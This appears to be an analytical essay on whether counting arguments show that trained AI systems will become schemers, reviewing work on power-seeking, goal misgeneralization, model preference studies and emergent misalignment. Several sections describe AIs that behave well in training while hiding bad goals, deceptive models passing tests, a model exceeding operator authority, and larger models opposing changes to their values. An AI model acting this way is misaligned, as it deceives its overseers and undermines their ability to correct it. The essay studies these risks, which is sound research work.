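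Suppose every program is a string of exactly 100 bits. Some bits must have particular values for the program to do its job, and the rest can be either 0 or 1.

| What the program does | Bits that must be right | Free bits | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a straight line through the training points | 20 | 80 | 2⁸⁰ |
| Stores the training points and does anything elsewhere | 60 | 40 | 2⁴⁰ |
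| Pursues a friendly goal | 50 | 50 | 2⁵⁰ |
| Pursues whatever goal the next bits describe | 30 | 70 | 2⁷⁰ |
| Pursues whatever goal the next bits describe, with extra machinery for behaving well in training | 55 | 45 | 2⁴⁵ |

If every string is equally likely, the straight line is about a trillion times more likely to be drawn than all the memorizing programs together. Drawing programs this way therefore doesn't lead to the false prediction that networks always overfit. A program that pursues an arbitrary goal is also about a million times more likely than the friendly one, because it doesn't matter what most of its bits describe. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that the list of goals starting with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than the list containing only "helpfulness", but an instruction to want whatever comes next is shorter than an instruction to want helpfulness.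 On this account, counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument.

The last row reverses the result: if scheming takes 25 bits of extra machinery, the friendly program is favored 32 to 1. The commenter would answer that any very capable AI already has this machinery, because an AI that plans well can work out that it should behave well in training. That may be true, but the bit count also excludes the time a program takes to run. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He notes that schemers and non-schemers would both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer would save only what it takes to turn such a concept into a goal.

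In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) doubted that anyone could estimate what share of a given network design's possible parameter settings leads to scheming. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands these settings well enough. Hubinger had also appealed to weighting programs by length, as AIXI does. Turner considered this even weaker than counting functions, because functions at least have something to do with neural networks. He accepted that some evidence supports counting parameter settings as an approximation to what training finds. That makes the method promising, but nobody has used it to produce a reliable figure for scheming.

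Turner claims that counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that a language model will become a schemer just because developers make it larger and fine-tune it on human feedback. He doesn't claim that making AI safe is easy, and he excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. This exception is important because Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is for goal-directed models trained on long tasks, so he and Turner could both be right.

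### "Most reward functions"

Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers that he now puts in this category, *Optimal policies tend to seek power* and *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*. Roughly, the earlier paper proves that in certain environments, an optimal agent keeps its options open under most reward functions. The theorems use "most" in a narrower sense, which readers can easily mistake for "most of the reward functions that developers are likely to use".

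Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The switched-off outcome gets the top score in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or 75%. The same is true of any four different scores. Here, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to arrange the same scores among the outcomes.

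The theorem avoids the difficulty of spreading probability evenly over infinitely many reward functions, because it only compares rearrangements of each one. But it counts every rearrangement once, and developers don't choose a reward function by shuffling scores. If they reward the agent most for accepting a shutdown, they have chosen one of the six exceptions, which the theorem allows.

The theorem also describes the best behaviour under a given reward function, which may not be what a network learns when developers train it with that function. Turner stresses that in modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters. It doesn't follow that the network will pursue reward, or whatever the reward function measures. He writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. The theorems may still help explain instrumental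 convergence.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Critics disagree about whether this is another counting argument. Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that it is one and always has been. He cites the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", and a 2013 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy.

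Gyges compares this to a creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because almost no sequences of amino acids work. But evolution makes new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so it is fairly easy to get one by changing the other. AI developers also start from data that humans produced and earlier systems they can study, so the minds they can reach are a small and structured part of mindspace. Gyges accepts that some of these minds may be dangerous and objects only to treating disaster as inevitable.

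This is a good reply to an argument from the size of mindspace, but the quotations don't prove that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on one. The 2013 sentence is about a random utility function and includes no claim that training would produce one. Gyges takes "vanishingly unlikely" to make sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two sets. But an engineer who knows of a flaw in how the builders make bridges could call it vanishingly unlikely that their bridge will stand. "No matter how it was trained" is a claim about every available training method, and it needs evidence about those methods.

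In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment, so it could stay competent in new situations but stop wanting what its developers intended. Gyges considers this a better argument but thinks it still relies on counting possible goals, because Yudkowsky also refers to unbounded degrees of freedom in what an AI might want. It seems fairer to treat the two points separately, because if training corrects an AI's abilities more reliably than its goals, that is a reason to worry however many goals are possible.

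The book's online supplement comes closer to a counting argument in its explanation of why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." A critic in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that the same reasoning would rule out much that already works. Language models follow instructions in other languages even when developers taught them to follow instructions in English. In a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, an agent learned to run to the right. After its trainers moved the coin in a few per cent of the episodes, it learned to go for the coin, even though countless stranger rules would have fitted those episodes equally well.

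A defender replied that he weighted the possible rules by his best estimates of what networks tend to learn, rather than treating them all as equally likely, and that the rules he didn't want still vastly outweighed the ones he did. This version of the argument is about training, and it avoids the objection to treating the rules as equally likely. But he gave no calculation, and the critic could fairly ask why the same weighting didn't predict failure for today's assistants. Another commenter answered that a game-playing agent is too weak to scheme, whereas a very capable AI could give the right answers in training for the sake of almost any goal. If so, success with weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, but counting possible goals can't show that the strong ones would scheme.

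### Counts with their distributions stated

The table sets out the distribution each count needs, and whether the resulting argument is a good guide to what developers will build.

| What someone counts | Distribution the argument needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and unfriendly goals | Every goal is equally likely | Fails, because neither developers nor training methods draw goals this way |
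| Functions that fit the training data | Every such function is equally likely | Fails, because networks would almost never succeed on new examples |
| Schemers and other models that score highly | Every high-scoring model is about equally likely | Unsupported as a forecast, but gives some reason to investigate scheming |
| Parameter settings | Every setting is weighted by how likely training is to reach it | Could succeed, but nobody has good enough estimates |
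| Rearrangements of a reward function | Every rearrangement counts once | Sound as mathematics, but not a forecast |

If someone knew the weights, the weighted count of parameter settings would be correct by definition, but it may no longer be a counting argument. The critic of the book's supplement raised this doubt with the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. The defender answered that one can still count if one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability. They agree about the arithmetic, but the conclusion in the coin example depends almost entirely on the probabilities.

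Some pessimists' own estimates also depend more on the effects of training than on the initial count. In the May 2026 discussion, a commenter who defended counting put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. He guessed that training it to predict human text would raise the chance to about 20%, and that further training might raise it to 50%. He said these were the first numbers he thought of. He believed that almost all the work lay in finding out how training changes the odds, so he would have reached much the same final estimate if he had started from one in a million.

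## How the way AI is built changes the odds

Estimating how likely an AI is to have particular goals requires knowing how it came to have them. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggested looking for the probability of a set of values given the conditions in which an agent develops. For example, an agent's whole environment might be a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can do better over time by cooperating. Such agents might converge on cooperation as a value, even though many other values are possible.

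For the AIs that companies build, the conditions include the developers' aims, the data they train on and the inductive bias of the training method, which is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Developers also test their models and release only some of them, and they make mistakes at every stage. For a goal *g*, the usual rule for conditional probabilities puts these together:

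P(*g* | released) = P(*g* | training) × P(released | *g*) ÷ P(released)

Aims, data and inductive bias affect the probability that training produces *g*. Testing affects the probability that a model with *g* gets released.

A commenter on Beren Millidge's essay proposed that deleting AIs that misbehave could create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness, provided that AI develops very slowly and the AIs aren't deceptive. Rejecting models that misbehave can reduce the share with bad goals even when some models are deceptive, but it doesn't remove the deceptive ones. Suppose a company trains 100 models. Seventy have good goals, 20 have bad goals and misbehave openly, and 10 have bad goals but behave well whenever someone tests them. If the tests reject only the 20 that misbehave openly, the company releases the other 80, and the share with bad goals falls from 30% to 12.5%. But all 10 deceptive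 models remain, so their share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

### Building an AI or growing one

The commenter who objected to "random potshots" at mindspace argued mainly that developers are deliberately trying to build copies of human minds. Another participant replied that "build" is the wrong word, because developers grow an AI through a process they don't fully understand and steer its outward behaviour, hoping this gives them the kind of mind they want. This participant would have been much more optimistic if people really were building AIs.

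The first commenter replied that nobody fully understands any sufficiently complex software, but engineers can still learn how it works by experimenting on it, and they don't have to get it right the first time. The other participant thought ordinary software was different because somebody understands each part of it, so those people could eventually write a full explanation together. This participant said we may not be even 10% of the way to such an explanation for AI, and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone before they could try again. The first commenter answered that nobody had demonstrated this last claim.

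Growing something without understanding it doesn't make a bad result likely. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still produced animals that mostly like people, though they also unintentionally produced breeds with bad hips. But breeders could see the results and try again with the next litter, so the comparison supports the optimist only if AI developers can do the same. The two commenters therefore disagree more about whether developers will be able to correct their mistakes than about how AI is made.

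Training data may make human-like conduct more likely, because a model that predicts human writing well has to learn a lot about what people want, though it need not have the same goals. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* treats such a model as a simulator that can produce many different characters, rather than as a single agent that persists over time. Some of those characters may have no goals at all. If this is right, the likelihood of a friendly goal depends partly on which characters the model produces and how often.

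### Simple functions and the wrong goal

In 2019 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis published a study of the inductive bias of neural networks. One tiny network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸) that the network might compute. The researchers set its parameters at random many times and recorded which function resulted. Some simple functions came up again and again. If every function had been equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

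Training doesn't set parameters at random, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2021) compared how often training arrives at a function with how often random parameters that fit the training data compute it. The two were strongly correlated. To a first approximation, training finds simple functions because most parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions. This helps explain why networks overfit far less than we would expect from counting the functions they can compute.

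These studies are good evidence against treating all functions as equally likely, but they don't show whether training favours friendly goals. A bad goal can be as simple as a good one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, gives an example from the video game CoinRun. An agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

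Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem, so the same design and training method could produce either an agent that ran to the right or one that went for the coin, with much the same skill at the game. This is a small, real example of two goals being compatible with one level of ability, though that ability is far below what the orthogonality thesis is about. The experiment is more informative about odds, because a small change in the data made the intended goal much more likely without changing which goals were possible. But the researchers knew exactly which two goals their data had failed to distinguish, whereas developers of a general assistant may not know this about their own data.

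### Whether capable models prefer the same things

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that capable models from different companies have similar preferences. One might expect very different preferences if they depended only on accidents of training. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured the first option.

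They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. If *x*'s mean is 1 higher than *y*'s and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time. When the formula fits well, the model's choices follow a single ranking. The formula fitted larger models better, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

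The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models learned similar preferences because companies train them on overlapping data.

This is evidence that capability and preferences are correlated, at least among the language models of early 2025, but not that capability causes the convergence. Pupils who share a textbook will agree more about its contents the better they read, but with another book they might have agreed on something else. Part of the trend may also come from noise, because a weak model that answers erratically will look unlike every other model even if it has the same underlying tendencies.

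Some of the preferences that emerged were unfriendly. By the study's calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, which is some comfort to anyone who hopes that intelligence brings morality. But they also tended to be more opposed to having their values changed.

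Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations not covered in the training. If the same model can have either set of preferences, models' convergence on shared preferences is not evidence that their level of ability requires them.

### Critics of the preference studies

These choices may not amount to values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step "ladders". They then checked the ladders with another AI model and discarded the doubtful ones, which left 100.

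They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test over all seven steps, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
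| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip between neighbouring steps is enough to fail, but it also passes a model that always rejects a ladder's statements, since its rate of choosing them never falls. The percentages therefore don't measure coherence on an absolute scale, but they are evidence against the claim that values reliably become more coherent as models become more capable.

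Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accepted that models have consistent rankings and asked whether they act on them. They first worked out the rankings of seven models, which predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

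| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward or low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort or not | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The result for rewards was indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, and did when told to try harder, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked high didn't improve their writing. They wrote worse for harmful causes, which the researchers had picked because developers had probably trained the models against them. Training had apparently affected the models' behavior in this case, even though their own rankings had not.

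Zhou and Ackerman did not test every way a preference could guide action. A model might not believe the sponsor exists, or it might act on its ranking when choosing what to do but not when deciding how well to do it. *Utility Engineering* reported that the largest models named their top-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But naming a favourite painting is close to the original task of stating a preference. A paperclip maximizer would not only rank paperclips first in a questionnaire but also work harder to get them.

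How researchers measure a model's preferences also affects what they find. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from these choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports 97% consistency for the original method when the options appear in reverse order, but argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which it is deployed.

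Even perfectly consistent conduct would not directly reveal an AI's final goal. Two AIs may both decline to steal, one because it cares about honesty and the other because it thinks someone is watching. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point with decision theory. An agent's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so they stay the same if we double the weight it gives to one possibility, halve the utilities of all outcomes under that possibility, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which combination of beliefs and goals produced them.

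### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, changed a capable model's behavior much more than they intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The examples had nothing to do with politics or ethics, yet the resulting model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans and gave harmful advice on matters unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

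The same kind of insecure code didn't have this broad effect when the user in the examples asked for it in order to teach a class on computer security. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly harm a user, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

Training on six thousand examples probably didn't make GPT-4o much less capable, so the experiment suggests that models with roughly the same abilities can behave very differently. This supports the idea behind the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't demonstrate an agent with a bad final goal. The model still gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, and an agent determined to harm humanity would be unlikely to reveal its plans at random.

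The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong either, since the researchers chose data that few companies would use on purpose. It does suggest that a model's traits are linked. This makes errors more dangerous, because a fault in a small part of the data can affect the model's behavior more widely. It also weakens the idea that developers must hit thousands of separate targets to make an AI friendly. If bad traits come together, good ones may too, and teaching a model to be honest in one area could make it more considerate in others.

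### A failed test and a repaired fault

Suppose a company tests a new model internally before release, finds that it doesn't reliably stay within what its operators have authorized, and decides not to release it. The company presumably wanted a model that respects limits and had strong commercial reasons to build one. Its good aims and great resources would not have been enough to produce that model, but its testing would have caught the problem before release.

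In the formula for released models, this would be evidence that training can fail and that testing can catch the failure before release. But one model is far too few to estimate how often training fails. The tests also wouldn't show what the model ultimately wants, if it wants anything. An agent may exceed its authority because it is pursuing a goal of its own or because it is too eager to finish the task someone gave it.

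The month before, automated researchers at Anthropic (AI systems that carry out research) had mitigated ten target failures. This is some evidence that developers can correct faults after they find them, and that AI can do part of the work. But someone has to recognize a failure before anyone can target it, and a model that hides a bad goal well might never produce a failure that anyone recognizes. Mitigating a failure also does not necessarily remove its cause.

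Both examples involve models that people can still test, retrain and withhold. Future systems may be better at recognizing tests, and their developers may use different methods, so we could learn little about a superintelligence even from real cases of these kinds. The preference studies are limited in the same way. If GPT-4o's odd preferences came from its training text, a system that learns mainly by acting in the world might have quite different ones.

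### Selection for intelligence

Some writers think the long-run odds depend less on any company's methods than on a general tendency of intelligent agents. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay in the tradition of the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that training, self-improvement and competition are likely to produce one. It argues that agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent should have an advantage over those whose goals don't. The winners should increasingly value intelligence itself, though the essay doesn't predict that they will be kind to humans.

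The argument depends on how difficult it is to keep a narrow goal. A machine that values paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics improves. It also has to go on valuing them after discovering that it does so only because of an accident of training, and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. A rival whose goal is simply to become more capable avoids these difficulties.

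Even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips shrinks by 1% relative to its rivals in each round. Its relative size falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 rounds and to about 0.004% after 1,000. But in Christiano's model of a single contest, a 5% handicap barely changed the odds of winning. The selection argument therefore depends on many rounds of competition, which a paperclip maximizer that defeats all its rivals early may never face.

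The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that even an agent in sole control would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, all of which take intelligence. But as Yudkowsky's argument about the aliens suggests, an agent can cultivate intelligence as a means to another goal. An agent with no competitors could use whatever resources it needs to stay in power and devote the rest to making paperclips.

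One reader doubted that selection favours intelligence. They argued that ants succeed because they fit their surroundings, and that many simple agents that copied themselves quickly might overwhelm a few clever ones. The author answered that ants don't compete with humans for control of the world, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt. That answer works for ants because they evolve slowly, but it works less well for software that can copy itself in seconds.

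Another commenter objected that the essay argued against the wrong claim. The strong form of the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and the commenter accepted that competition makes some goals more likely than others. This objection seems right, but the essay is still useful as an argument about odds. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* similarly notes that a species that strives for its own extinction is possible but would be unlikely to evolve. The essay also lists findings that would count against it, such as agents that pursue intelligence routinely losing to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments, so experiments could test how strong the pressure is.

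### Compression and changing concepts

A different argument, from a series on the AI Alignment Forum, leads back to something like the paperclip maximizer. It has three steps:

1. More intelligent agents represent the world more compactly, as a physicist replaces a table of measurements with a law.
2. The simplest goals are ones that add up a score over many small parts and apply everywhere, such as filling the universe with copies of one tiny pattern.
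3. If the pressure towards compact representations also affects goals, increasingly intelligent AIs will tend towards goals of this kind.

Training might not prevent an AI from ending up with a goal like making tiny patterns, even though developers wouldn't reward a machine for making them. A schemer would behave the same whatever its long-term goal was, so that goal could become simpler without changing its behavior. In this argument, such an AI is like a utilitarian who begins with many values, such as honesty and dignity, and reduces them to pleasure. Taken to an extreme, this view would have us fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

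Its author offered it only to show that such an outcome is plausible. The third step is the weakest. One reader objected that a goal isn't a description of the world, so an agent whose picture of the world improves can translate its old goal into the new terms without making the goal simpler. The author answered that human goals and beliefs are not so separate, since wanting something is often much like deeply believing that it would be good.

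Another reader pointed out that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a human more complex goals than a dog. A great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. A more intelligent mind may hold each idea more compactly, but it also has more ideas. This looks like a serious problem for the argument, because the few comparisons available suggest the opposite.

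A bias towards simplicity can therefore support either hope or fear. Belrose and Pope thought it would work against schemers, but under the compression argument, it would lead to a universe full of tiny patterns. Deciding between these views requires knowing which goals are simple for the particular system being trained, and the experiments with small networks don't measure this.

Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. Human desires for food or approval, for example, developed long before anyone knew about atoms. Someone who comes to understand the world in terms of physics has to decide what those desires refer to, and there may be no single right answer. Wanting paperclips may likewise come naturally only to a mind of roughly human intelligence.

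She also argues that thinking reveals connections between values. A person who finds that two cases differ in no important respect may stop treating them differently, and this is hard to describe as only a change of belief. If she is right, intelligence and goals are correlated. But someone who translates an old goal into new concepts can often keep much of what mattered in it. A paperclip maximizer may revise its definition of "paperclip" many times and still place no value on people.

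One reader asked whether this changed anything in practice, since different superintelligences could still end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to humans. Taylor replied that it reduces how much influence people can have, because their current values can't be carried over intact. She guesses that the relationship is close to convergence, about "3 degrees off" on a scale where 90 is complete independence, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures.
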